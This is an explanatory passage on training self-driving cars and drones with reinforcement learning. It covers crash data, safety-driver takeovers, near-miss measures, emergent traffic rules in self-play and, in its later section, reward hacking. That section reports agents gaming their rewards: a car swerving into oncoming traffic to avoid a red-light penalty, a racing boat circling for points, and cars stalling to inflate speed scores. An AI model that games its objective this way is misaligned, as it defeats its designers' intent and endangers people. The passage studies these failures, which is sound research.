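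Gandhi and colleagues crashed the drone on purpose because recordings of human pilots, who avoid obstacles, contain no crashes to learn from. The drone's accelerometer recorded when each impact happened. The researchers labelled camera images from the start of a flight as safe for flying forward and those from just before the impact as unsafe, and discarded the ones in between. They then trained a network to tell the two kinds apart. This is classification rather than reinforcement learning, although the drone later flew with the trained network and collected more crashes where the network failed.

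To steer, the drone runs the network on the whole camera image and on its left and right parts. If the whole image looks safe, the drone flies forward, turning towards the side that looks safer. Otherwise it stops and turns until the view ahead looks clear.

The table gives the average distance flown before a collision, in metres. The comparison method estimates depth from a single camera image and uses it to steer. The human pilots also saw only the camera image.

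| Place | Depth estimates | Trained on crashes | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Hallway | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
| Hallway with chairs | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |
| Hall with right-angled turns | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |

The drone trained on crashes flew two to nine times as far as the one using depth estimates, and farther than the human pilots in two of the six places. Each figure is an average of only five flights, and the training data included the office floor and the building entrance. Still, the crash-trained drone beat the one using depth estimates in all six places, with the largest advantage at the glass doors, where depth is hard to estimate.

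These machines learned from a label on the moments before contact, not from the damage itself. Anything else that reliably marks those moments can supply the same label, and a full-sized car needs such a substitute for a collision.

### When the safety driver takes over

To protect their drone, Kahn and colleagues had a pilot take control whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm recorded each takeover as a collision.

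*Learning to Drive in a Day* applies the idea to a car that carries people. A team from Wayve, a British self-driving company, trained a two-seat electric Renault Twizy to follow the lane on 250 metres of private road using one camera. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The score depended on how far the car had driven by then, so a takeover needed no separate penalty.

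A car that drove straight needed a takeover every 23 metres. The more successful of the two learning methods first compressed the camera image into a short list of numbers. After 11 practice episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered less than 200 metres in total, it completed the road without a takeover. The other method learned from the raw image, took 37 minutes and still needed one takeover. The team had tuned the settings in a simulator beforehand, and the task was easy, with an empty road and a very low speed.

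A safety driver sometimes takes over when the car has done nothing wrong. In the Twizy trial, this was usually because another driver wanted to use the road. If these episodes had counted in training, the car would have learned to avoid good driving. The team therefore gave the safety driver an "undo" command, which discarded the episode and restored the network to its earlier state. This left a person to decide which failures were the car's fault, a judgement that Sony AI found hard to automate for collisions in racing.

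In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, the car learns from a takeover only that something went wrong. *From Learning to Mastery*, by a Tianjin University team, also uses what the driver does next. Its method has no reward function. When the driver takes over, training assigns a value of 1 to the driver's action and −1 to the action the policy had chosen in the same situation. It then spreads these values to the moments before the takeover, much as a critic spreads the effect of a crash.

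The team trained the car on campus roads with real pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. Takeovers became less frequent, then rose at around 50,000 steps, when the team introduced busier scenes. They had fallen again by step 60,000. The car also completed a second route that it had not trained on. The paper reports a training time of about two hours, although 100,000 steps at ten a second take nearly 2.8 hours.

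A comparison in a simulator called MetaDrive gives an idea of how many crashes takeovers can prevent. During training, the car with a human supervisor had about 32 collisions, compared with about 45,000 for a car that learned by PPO and 7,900 for one that learned by soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm. Those two cars practised for 20 times as many steps, but they also crashed more often per 1,000 steps, with 45 collisions for PPO and 7.9 for SAC, compared with 0.6 for the supervised car. In tests after training, the supervised car reached its destination 83% of the time, compared with 44% for PPO and 73% for SAC. However, a person had to supervise its training throughout and drive for 14,800 of the 50,000 steps.

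One weakness of takeovers as a training signal is that they become rarer as the car improves, so the Wayve team expects the signal to weaken. The same shortage of examples makes learning from rare accidents slow.

A takeover shows where the driver lost confidence, which may be well before the point where the car would have hit something. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide approaches a gap of 2.6 metres between parked vans. It has 35 centimetres to spare on each side, enough to get through slowly. If the driver always takes over when there is less than 50 centimetres on either side, the car learns that the gap is too narrow. Because the driver took over, nobody finds out whether the car would have got through.

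A nervous driver may still be a good teacher. The Wayve team found in their simulator that ending episodes conservatively led to a better policy. An inconsistent driver is probably worse, because the same position then counts as a failure one day and as good driving the next.

### Near misses and time to collision

A near miss is an event without contact in which the time or distance left was dangerously small. A computer can measure it without relying on a person's judgement. The usual measure for one car following another is time to collision, the time until they would touch if both kept their present speeds:

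TTC = gap / (speed of rear car − speed of front car)

If the rear car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the front car at 10 m/s and the gap is 20 metres, the time to collision is 20/5 = 4 seconds. If neither car changes speed, after 2.5 seconds the gap is 7.5 metres and the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. An engineer can turn this into a penalty that rises steadily from 0 when the time to collision is 3 seconds to 1 at contact. The rear car then gets no penalty at 4 seconds and a penalty of 0.5 at 1.5 seconds, before it hits anything.

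The main attraction of learning from near misses is that they are more common than crashes. Suppose, for illustration, that a crash happens once in a million episodes and a near miss once in a thousand. A training batch of 10,000 episodes would then contain about ten near misses and almost certainly no crash. Whenever near misses are much more common than crashes, the car has many of them to learn from for each crash.

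Fewer near misses only mean fewer crashes if the share of near misses that turn into crashes stays about the same. With the numbers above, a million episodes contain 1,000 near misses and one crash. If training halves the near misses by removing mild ones, such as following too closely in slow traffic, but leaves the serious ones at junctions, there may still be one crash per million episodes. Whether this happens depends on the policy and the traffic, and only a count of actual crashes can show it.

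The formula also misses some dangers completely. Two cars travelling five metres apart, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h), have no defined time to collision because the gap isn't closing. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does the same half a second later, they collide 1.5 seconds after the front car starts braking. The safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety covers this case.

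Time to collision can also give false alarms. A car doing 10 m/s, 15 metres behind a stationary queue, has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, but it can stop in time by braking at 3.3 m/s², which is firm but well within what its brakes can do. If the sensors fail to detect an object, the car can't calculate a time to collision for it, so the most dangerous near misses may never enter the data.

### A language model as the judge of danger

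Intentions are also hard to infer from distance and speed. A pedestrian standing on the pavement may be as close to the car as one stepping into the road. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) try to capture this difference with vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on images and text together. These models can take half a second to two seconds to assess a scene, which is too long for a car that has to react within a tenth of a second. Huang and colleagues therefore use them only during training, to help calculate the reward.

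The reward calculation starts with an overhead image of the traffic. A model called CLIP measures how closely the image matches each of two sentences, "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The safety score is higher when the image matches the first sentence more closely and the second less closely. If the front camera also shows a pedestrian, a cyclist, a motorcycle or an animal, a larger model generates a description of the risk from the latest few frames, such as "a pedestrian is crossing ahead". The score drops as the camera image matches that description more closely.

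The safety score, scaled between 0 and 1, sets a target speed, and the car earns less reward the further its speed is from that target. If the top speed is 30 km/h and the score is 0.2, the target is 6 km/h. A car that slows to 6 km/h earns the full speed reward, while one that continues at 24 km/h earns 40% of it. Training multiplies the speed reward by similar factors for keeping to the lane and driving steadily. The car is therefore rewarded for slowing down in a scene that looks dangerous, whether or not a collision follows.

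Huang and colleagues trained and tested all the cars in the CARLA simulator, with 20 each of cars, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. In the standard version, they kept a large collision penalty on top of the safety score. That car completed 57% of its test routes, compared with 40% for VLM-RL, the group's earlier method, which uses only the two fixed sentences. A car whose only signal was −1 for a collision learned to avoid crashes by hardly moving, averaging 0.45 km/h and completing no routes.

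They then removed the collision penalty and retrained three of the methods. Hitting another vehicle still ended the episode, but hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did not. The third method, ChatScene-PPO, has a hand-written reward for smooth driving. The table shows results from training, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Episodes with a vehicle collision | Episodes with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist collision | Total collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
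|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 81% | 33% | 556 |
| VLM-RL | 17% | 34% | 608 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 23% | 27% | 476 |

The vehicle collisions don't show whether a car can learn without a penalty, because they still end the episode, and the car loses the reward it would have earned afterward. Each step in DriveVLM-RL earns between 0 and 1, so if a car averages 0.5 a step and the discount factor is 0.99 (both assumed here), a car that hits a vehicle loses about 50 points of discounted future reward.

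Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are a fairer test, and DriveVLM-RL has the lowest figures for these. VLM-RL has the highest, probably because its two sentences mention only cars. But the total for DriveVLM-RL varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 176, more than its lead over either of the others. Three runs are too few to be confident of the ranking. Even the best of the three methods hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist in about one in four episodes.

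DriveVLM-RL without the penalty completed 50% of the test routes, ChatScene-PPO 47% and VLM-RL 40%. Each method was tested on ten routes with three trained policies, so first and second place differ by one drive out of 30. Impact speeds differed more, averaging 0.7 km/h for DriveVLM-RL and 4.6 km/h for VLM-RL, which suggests that the DriveVLM-RL car had usually braked before contact. These averages are based on roughly six collisions for DriveVLM-RL and four for VLM-RL.

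Huang and colleagues present this as a step towards training without real crashes, since letting a car learn from them is unacceptable. Their experiment shows that a judgement about images can replace part of the collision penalty, but each car still had hundreds of collisions in the simulator during training, so it doesn't show that a car can learn without them. The standard version, with its collision penalty, also depended heavily on where it trained. It completed 57% of routes in its training town but only about 6% in four other towns in the same simulator.

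## Which driving rules appear without being programmed?

A penalty for collisions doesn't determine which car goes first through a gap between parked vans, so the cars also need a rule for that. Simulated cars that train together often develop such rules without an engineer writing them. Whether a rule appeared on its own depends on what the reward already encouraged. For example, a car that loses points for leaving the centre of its lane will learn to stay there simply because of that penalty.

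### Seven rules from a simple reward

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, tested what cars learn from a very simple reward. A car gets +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting another car or leaving the road. Both cars in a collision get the penalty, whoever caused it, and the episode ends for both. Two smaller penalties discourage jerky control and slow progress, and each adds up to at most 1 over a trip. The reward has no term for lanes, traffic lights or turn order.

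All the cars share one policy, trained with PPO. Each car's simulated lidar sensor measures the distance to the nearest object in many directions, up to 50 metres. The policy receives the last five readings, so it can estimate how fast other cars are moving. To make the sensor imperfect, the researchers blanked out a random share of the measurements at every step. Near a traffic light, a car also receives one of three numbers for the light's state, with no indication of what each number means.

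In most of the experiments, the cars follow a fixed path and choose only their acceleration. In the lane experiments, the cars also choose their path, but only at the start of the trip, so they can't change lanes later.

| Rule | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying traffic lights | Which signal cars had when they entered a four-way junction | Fewer violations with more cars and with noisier sensors |
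| Keeping to a lane | Sideways distance from the middle of the road | With eight cars, two lanes on the right-hand side |
| First come, first served | Whether the car that reached the junction first also left first | 85% of the time |
| Signalling | How closely a car's one-bit message matched its heading | Closer match with noisier sensors |
| Fast lanes | Positions of faster and slower cars on a one-way road | Faster cars on the right, slower cars on the left |
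| Safe distance | Gap compared with the braking distance at the closing speed | Kept 98% of the time |
| Slowing for pedestrians | Distance from people on a crossing | Most cars stayed over 6 metres away and could have stopped |

Part of the 85% may involve no yielding, because a car that leaves the junction before the next one arrives also counts as "first come, first served". The share did rise during training, however, which suggests that the cars learned at least some of the rule.

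For the safe distance, Pal and colleagues required a gap of

(Δv)² / 2a

where Δv is how much faster the rear car is moving than the front car, and a is the hardest it can brake. A car closing at 6 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 3 metres. But if both cars are doing 15 m/s, the required gap is zero, so a car can follow dangerously closely and still pass. By the same measure, human drivers in nuScenes, a set of recordings from real roads, kept a safe distance 99.6% of the time. The simulated cars rarely approached each other too fast, but the result doesn't establish that they left the following distance a driving instructor would want.

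The fast lanes are the reverse of those in countries that drive on the right, where faster traffic keeps left. The choice is a convention, like which side of the road to drive on. The meaning of the traffic lights was also arbitrary, so after each training run the researchers watched the cars to find out which of the three numbers had come to mean "stop".

### Why noisy sensors and heavy traffic matter

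A traffic light can determine which car goes first even if there is no penalty for ignoring it. It works like the rule for the parked vans, because if one car always goes when its number comes up, the other does best to wait.

Cars learn to obey traffic lights this way only if there are other cars to hit. A car that trained alone at the junction did not need the lights. Cars violated the signals less often when more of them trained together, and also when their sensors were noisier. Pal and colleagues conclude that traffic density and imperfect perception are the two conditions that matter most.

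A short calculation shows why. Suppose another car is crossing with probability d when the light is red, and the sensor misses it with probability m. Waiting for the light costs c. A collision costs about 2, because the car loses 1 as a penalty and also loses the reward of 1 for arriving. A car that always waits at a red light loses c. A car that relies on its sensor instead, and goes whenever it detects nothing, loses on average

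2dm + cd(1 − m)

The first part comes from collisions with cars the sensor missed, and the second from waiting for cars it detected. Suppose c is 0.05, an invented figure. If another car is crossing half the time, obeying the light is better once the sensor misses more than about 2.6% of crossing cars. If another car is crossing only 10% of the time, the sensor has to miss more than 23% before obeying is better, and at an empty junction obeying is never better.

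Lanes appeared under similar conditions. When there were few cars, they drove around the middle of the junction as if it were a roundabout, but with more cars, they kept to one side of the road and used the traffic lights. Blanking out 25% or 50% of the lidar measurements made the cars keep to their lanes more consistently, because a car with unreliable measurements is safer away from oncoming traffic. At 75%, training worked poorly, presumably because too little information remained. Eight cars formed lanes even without added noise. Lidar can't detect what is behind a vehicle or where that vehicle is about to turn, so even a perfect reading leaves some uncertainty.

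### Negotiating a merge

In *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, Tang (2019) of Apple studied one difficult situation, a stretch of road where two streams of traffic join and many cars have to cross over to reach their exit. He traced the lanes from a satellite image and placed up to ten other cars on them. The learner gains 100 points for reaching its exit and loses 250 for leaving the road. The penalty for a collision starts at 100 points and rises to 500 over the first 1,000 updates, the kind of gradual increase that Knox and colleagues later recommended.

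Training had three stages. In the first, the learner drove only among rule-based cars. The second stage added copies of the first-stage policy and of the current policy. The third added copies of the second-stage policy, so the learner met four kinds of driver.

After self-play, the learner merged successfully in 98% of attempts, compared with 63% for the rule-based drivers. The rule-based drivers crashed in fewer than 1% of their attempts, so most of their failures were not collisions. A learner trained without self-play succeeded in 95% of attempts among rule-based cars. When half of the other cars were copies of itself, its success rate fell to 77% and its collision rate rose from 4% to 12%, because it had learned to rely on the habits of the rule-based drivers.

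The final policy succeeded in 98% of attempts in the mixed traffic it had trained in. Among rule-based cars alone it succeeded in 93%, slightly less than the first-stage policy, although with 250 attempts per test the difference could be due to chance. Self-play therefore made the policy better at handling a mix of drivers, but not at handling rule-based cars alone.

The trained cars overtook to reach a gap, braked to let others in, and switched on a turn signal before merging. The reward has no term for overtaking or yielding. It deducts 0.1 whenever the turn signal is on, so signalling can raise a car's total reward only if it changes what other drivers do. Tang shows these habits in individual examples but doesn't count them, and the rule-based cars already used turn signals, so the trained cars didn't have to invent signalling from scratch. The reward directly encourages lane keeping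 by deducting points for every metre a car strays from the lane centre, so that rule didn't emerge on its own.

### One policy for every road user

Tang's training covered about 278 hours of driving at one merge. Gigaflow, which another team at Apple presented in 2025, covered about 9,500 years of driving across whole towns, with no scripted situations. It runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The worlds use eight maps with 136 km of road, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors into 128 versions. It places the road users at random and gives each one a destination and up to three waypoints. The full 1.6 billion km of driving cost under $8,000 in computing, or less than $5 per million km.

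One policy controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. It receives the size of the vehicle it is driving and how sharply that vehicle can accelerate and steer, so it can take a slim vehicle through a gap too narrow for a truck. It treats pedestrians as very small vehicles. *SHRED* (2026) calls this a limitation, since people on foot don't move like cars, and instead trains each type of road user with its own movement and reward. The shared policy also receives its own reward weights, which vary between drivers to produce different driving styles, but not anyone else's.

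The reward has nine terms. Where the table gives a range or an upper limit, the weight differs from driver to driver.

| What the term covers | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision | −(0 to 3), and a further −0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −(0 to 1) |
| Harsh acceleration or sudden changes in it | Up to −0.1 for each limit exceeded |
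| Lane position and direction | Up to −0.0075 per second for each metre off-centre, and larger penalties for driving against traffic |
| Driving forwards at more than 2.5 m/s | +0.0025 per second |
| Reversing | Up to −0.0075 per second |
| Time spent moving | −0.000025 per second |

None of these terms covers yielding, turn order, merging or following distance. The cars need some way to settle who goes first, because the simulator switches off every traffic light in 20% of episodes and removes many individual lights in the rest. They also have to cope with faulty cars. Up to 5% of cars occasionally can't see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake hard at random. Training excludes the faulty cars' decisions, but other cars still lose reward for colliding with them.

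Cusumano-Towner and colleagues use a method called advantage filtering to discard uneventful moments, in which the critic's prediction was about right. They keep a running average of the largest absolute advantage in each batch and drop every decision whose absolute advantage is less than 1% of that average. If the average is 3 points, they drop decisions with advantages between −0.03 and 0.03.

The filter more than doubles training speed, from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second. The researchers had expected only this gain in speed, but in a shorter comparison the filter also produced a better driver. Without it, the cars ran out of time on up to 5% of their goals, no matter how long training continued.

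### From crashing to merging

To see when the cars learned to merge, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built a test in which an accident blocks all but one lane of a highway. Copies of the policy drive all the cars, and each version of the policy gets 100 attempts.

After 10⁸ training steps, where a step is one decision by one car, the cars leave their lanes and crash. After 10⁹ they drive forwards without colliding and sometimes change lanes, but they can't merge across several lanes, so only the cars on the right get past. They begin to merge at 5 × 10⁹ steps, although cars in the leftmost lane still usually fail. After 10¹⁰ steps, or 3 million km, some of those cars get through too. After 10¹¹ steps, or 90 million km, all the cars reliably get through without incident.

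Collision avoidance probably comes first because a car can learn much of it alone, by braking. Merging requires one car to leave a gap and another to use it, and neither habit helps until the other exists. Based on the distances they covered, the cars averaged 1 m/s over the first 10¹⁰ steps, slower than walking pace, and about 5 m/s over the whole run.

A second test closes several roads so that three streams of traffic have to merge into one without traffic lights. The cars learn the right turn first, then the left turn across traffic and the U-turn. All three become reliable only after 10¹² steps, ten times as many as the highway test needs.

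These tests involve only copies of one policy, which may depend on one another's habits as Tang's first-stage cars depended on rule-based traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* gives reason for concern, since it found that with a simple reward, the at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high among rule-based cars as among copies.

### Results in other simulators

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore tested Gigaflow's policy, without further training, in three simulators that other groups had built. In CARLA, cars drive routes of one to three kilometres through virtual towns. nuPlan and Waymax use 8- to 14-second traffic situations from real recordings. The earlier methods in the table were trained or designed for the particular test.

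| Test | Measure | Best earlier method | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (Longest6 routes) | Driving score out of 100 | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan | Driving score out of 100 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | Situations with a collision | 4.6% | 0.43% |

The CARLA result is the least surprising of the three because Gigaflow's training maps are altered versions of CARLA's towns. The nuPlan and Waymax maps were new to the policy. In these tests, versions of the Intelligent Driver Model control how the other cars speed up and slow down. Only the starting positions, and in Waymax the paths, come from people, although the paper describes the tests as driving among human drivers.

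The researchers also reviewed recordings of every collision in the two tests. In nuPlan there were 15 in 1,118 situations. Nine were unavoidable because of sensor errors or because another road user started inside the car's outline. In four, a pedestrian who couldn't react walked into the car, and in two, another driver ran a red light. In Waymax there were 187 collisions. The researchers attributed 104 to the simulated drivers and 78 to situations that began with a collision, and judged the policy at fault in the other 5.

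In CARLA, the researchers attributed 33% of all violations to gridlock among the simulator's own cars, 20% to pedestrians and cyclists darting into the road, and 16% to unreliable checks for stop signs and red lights. Some or all of the remaining 31% may be the policy's own mistakes.

The developers made these judgements themselves, but one figure in the Waymax results supports them. When the simulator replays the human drives, it records collisions in 0.61% of situations, a higher rate than for Gigaflow's policy. The real drivers are very unlikely to have crashed that often in eight-second recordings, so many of these collisions must be errors in the data.

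Another test, from Waymo, scores how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. Gigaflow, which never saw human driving, scored 0.62, close to the 0.66 scored by the best method trained on human driving. Recordings of human driving scored 0.72. The range is narrow, since leaving every road user stationary scores 0.50. Sisask and colleagues could not match Gigaflow's scores when they tried a similar method in Tartu, though their cars almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without colliding.

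### Three million kilometres between incidents

Gigaflow's drivers average more than 3 million km between collisions or departures from the road, but they are tested in Gigaflow's own simulator, under easier conditions than in training. Every driver in the test has the highest penalties for collisions and running red lights, so nobody drives aggressively. Each world has 50 cars instead of up to 150, and the cars choose actions 15 times a second instead of about three. All the traffic lights work normally, and the simulator removes the random disturbances to the cars' movement and makes each car drive as if it were 10 cm larger on every side.

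The 3 million km correspond to 17.5 years of continuous driving at an average of about 20 km/h, typical of slow city traffic. The test doesn't involve perception either. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* goes further by training on simple rendered images, but these still leave out debris, unusual obstacles and weather.

### What emerged and what the reward contained

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that realistic driving "emerges entirely from self-play", which is true in the sense that they used no human recordings. But the reward already included some of what makes the driving look realistic. The cars stop at red lights and stay near the centre of their lanes partly because they lose points if they don't. The simulator also gives them the distance to the destination along each nearby lane, so they didn't have to learn to find their way.

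The reward has no term for turn order or for zipper merging, in which cars from two lanes take turns. Both follow from avoiding contact. Suppose two lanes narrow to one, and four cars are 0, 4, 8 and 12 metres from the merging point, with the first and third in the left lane and the second and fourth in the right. The first car goes, because the second would hit it by trying to get ahead. The second car is now nearest to the merging point, 4 metres ahead of the next car in the left lane. If the nearest car always goes first, the two lanes alternate. Every car can observe these distances, so one shared policy can follow this rule.

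The reward makes this order worth following. Gigaflow discounts future reward by 0.1% per step of 0.3 seconds, so a car with four rewards of 1 still ahead loses at most 0.04 by waiting three seconds. If its collision penalty is 3, waiting is better whenever going first carries more than about a 1.3% risk of contact. Each car in Gigaflow maximises only its own return, so it can learn to give way without being rewarded for the other car's progress. This makes Gigaflow stronger evidence for turn-taking than the earlier experiment by Pal and colleagues, in which the stated objective was the total return of all the cars.

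A red light is different, because crossing an empty junction on red causes no collision. In Gigaflow, the same car loses at most 0.13 in reward by waiting ten seconds. It does better to wait if its red-light penalty is higher than that, and to go when the way is clear if the penalty is close to zero. Without the penalty, every car would go when the way is clear. The lost reward could reach 0.72 at a light that stays red for a minute, which is why red lights in training last at most ten seconds.

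This is consistent with the finding that cars can learn to use traffic lights without any red-light penalty. Those cars learned to rely on the light when they couldn't be sure the junction was clear, and a car with no other traffic around didn't need it. The law, however, requires drivers to stop at a red light even when they can see that nobody is coming.

Lane centring also goes beyond what is needed to avoid contact. To avoid head-on collisions, cars must all keep left or all keep right, with enough room between them. They would be just as safe from one another if they all drove half a metre left of the lane centre. Lanes formed without a lane term in the 2020 experiment, so they might have formed in Gigaflow too, but its published results can't show this because every driver had at least a small penalty for leaving the lane centre. Testing it would require retraining the policy without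 the lane terms.

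## When does the car learn to score points instead of driving well?

A reward measures only the few things an engineer chose to count, and training adjusts the car's driving policy using that number alone. Through trial and error, the car also finds actions the engineer never considered. If one of them raises the total reward, training makes it more likely, whether it is a skilful way through a traffic jam or a way around the rules. Earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking.

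### Why training can't tell a clever move from an exploit

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which a learning program surprised its builders. One is a move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was so unconventional that some players suspected the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and people now play such moves themselves.

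Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare AlphaGo's move with the behaviour of a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The arm earned reward for the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the block upside down. In both cases, the algorithm found an unexpected way to raise its score. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, so they welcomed any legal way of winning. The arm's designers wanted the blocks stacked, and the height of the underside was only a rough sign of that. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to separate the two kinds of surprise, since the difference lies in what the designers intended. They add that a better algorithm can find a flaw in the reward that a weaker one would miss.

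The flaw can also be in the simulator. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, cars took sharp bends at speeds no real tyre could hold, because the simulator didn't limit grip. After the researchers added a friction limit, cars that entered a bend too fast ran wide.

Evaluation scores can hide the problem. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes simulated traffic whose driving style a researcher can adjust. An early version seemed to respond well to the speed setting, but most of the adjusted cars had raised their speed score by stalling. The researchers found this by also counting cars that moved less than 0.1 metres per step and comparing the average speed with that of the recorded drivers.

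### A boat that never finished the race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the boat circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

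The targets are an example of reward shaping, extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping speeds up learning, because a beginner that never reaches the finish line would otherwise get no useful signal. One form of it can't make circling profitable. The engineer assigns each situation s a value Φ(s) and gives the learner

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Let Φ be the distance covered along the course, and ignore discounting, so γ = 1. Ten metres forward earns 10 points and ten metres back loses 10, so a boat that returns to its starting point has gained nothing.

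Driving rewards often include shaping too. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed, in the form of rewards for habits such as staying near the lane centre or passing other vehicles. A car that earned a bonus each time it overtook could in principle drop back and pass the same truck repeatedly.

### Training on a map of Tartu

The Tartu study by Sisask and colleagues shows how such problems arise in ordinary traffic. Its map of the city has 436 km of lanes. Each episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and takes place in a random 200-metre-wide square of the map. The simulator places 32 vehicles in the square, ranging from bicycles to buses, and parks about a tenth of them. It also adds as many as 48 more stationary vehicles, along with pedestrians who cross the road on fixed paths. The traffic lights are off in half of the episodes. In the other half they change at random,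 with each state lasting up to ten seconds.

Sisask and colleagues trained two networks, each for eight to ten days on a single GPU. The Deep Sets network condenses each group of observed objects into one summary, while the Transformer can relate every object to every other. The Transformer got only 57 years of driving experience, compared with 630 for Deep Sets and 9,500 for Gigaflow. Each network has about 600,000 adjustable numbers, a tenth of Gigaflow's total.

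| Test | Measure | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (Leaderboard test routes) | Driving score out of 100 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA (LAV routes) | Driving score out of 100 | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA (LAV routes) | Route completed | 52% | 80% | 99% |
| CARLA (Longest6 routes) | Driving score out of 100 | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| CARLA (Longest6 routes) | Route completed | 36% | 67% | 99% |
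| Waymax | Situations with a collision | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

The CARLA comparison favours Gigaflow because Gigaflow trained on versions of the same towns. The Waymax comparison is fairer, but the Transformer still collided five times as often as Gigaflow. On the LAV routes, the Transformer drove much farther than Deep Sets but scored lower because it ran more red lights, and infractions reduce the driving score.

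The Transformer did learn some habits correctly. The researchers built 128 situations in Tartu where it had to change lanes before turning, and it turned from the wrong lane only once. It changed lanes early for most right turns but only one to three seconds before left turns. In CARLA, its collision rates with vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to Gigaflow's.

### Around the red light

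Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The Transformer had trained under a different rule from the one in the test. The training simulator penalises a car whose outline touches the stop line on red, while CARLA, used for the test, counts a violation if the car isn't fully inside the junction when the light changes.

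The other 16%, about 18 cases, were reward hacking. Each stop line in the Tartu simulator spans only the lane that enters the junction. The car pulled into the oncoming lane, drove around the stop line and entered the junction without a red-light penalty.

The reward discourages driving against traffic, but a rough calculation shows that the detour can still score higher than waiting. With the weights used in the tests, the car loses 1 point for crossing a red line and about 0.25 points for each second it drives against traffic. If we assume that the reward beyond the junction is 1 point and γ is 0.99 per 0.1-second step, driving over the line earns 0 overall, waiting five seconds earns 0.61, and spending one second in the oncoming lane earns 0.75. The detour beats waiting whenever the light stays red for more than about three seconds and no oncoming car is close.

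With γ at 0.999, a future reward would keep 0.95 of its value after a five-second wait, so the car would do better to wait. Gigaflow discounts future reward even more slowly, which might help explain why it ran so few red lights. The Transformer ran them at a rate at least 70 times as high, although Sisask and colleagues believe both teams modelled traffic lights in much the same way. The difference in CARLA's rule should have affected both policies, so it can't fully explain the gap either.

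Tests also use different standards for good driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as a collision, while nuPlan doesn't penalise it at all. Because nuPlan's score rewards progress and penalises hard braking, running the light can improve a car's score.

### Stop signs and crossings

The map of Tartu uses the same kind of line for stop signs and yield signs. Yield signs are much more common there, so the researchers chose not to penalise cars for crossing these lines without stopping. CARLA does require a stop, and the team reviewed 117 violations:

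| What happened | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No other vehicle was there, or none that mattered | 62% | 73 |
| The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% | 28 |
| The car didn't stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% | 16 |

The 73 cases would mostly be acceptable at a yield sign, so they reflect a rule the researchers deliberately left out. The 16 dangerous cases would be failures at either sign.

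Another test suggests that the policy ignores the signs. In 63 situations, one vehicle approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if neither slowed down. They never collided, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though it had right of way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, the order changed in only one situation. The vehicles had learned to take turns using some other cue.

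The car treated pedestrians similarly. When someone waited at a crossing, it stopped in 39% of 64 situations. When the pedestrian walked across anyway, it stopped in 14%, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut across in front in 15%. Driving behind someone avoids contact, which may be why the car learned to do it.

### Expecting others to give way

Sisask and colleagues also conclude that their policy relies too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. When a car pushes in among copies of itself, the others usually make room, but vehicles in the test simulators follow different rules. Of the Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA, two happened when it failed to yield at a four-way stop, three happened while it was overtaking in the oncoming lane and five were sideswipes. In 11% of the 56 Waymax failures the researchers examined, the car entered another vehicle's lane and that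 vehicle hit it.

The policy sometimes steers the car out to pass the vehicle ahead, and the car meets an oncoming vehicle. Both brake and stay where they are. In CARLA, the car got stuck this way or partway through a tight turn in 17% of runs. It left its route in 45% of runs, often after stopped vehicles blocked the way to its next waypoint.

Gigaflow discourages that kind of reliance by including cars that are inattentive or brake at random. Longer training among copies is no substitute for this exposure. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, cars trained longer still collided more in unfamiliar traffic than in familiar traffic, and the difference was larger with the more detailed reward.

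### What each repair would change

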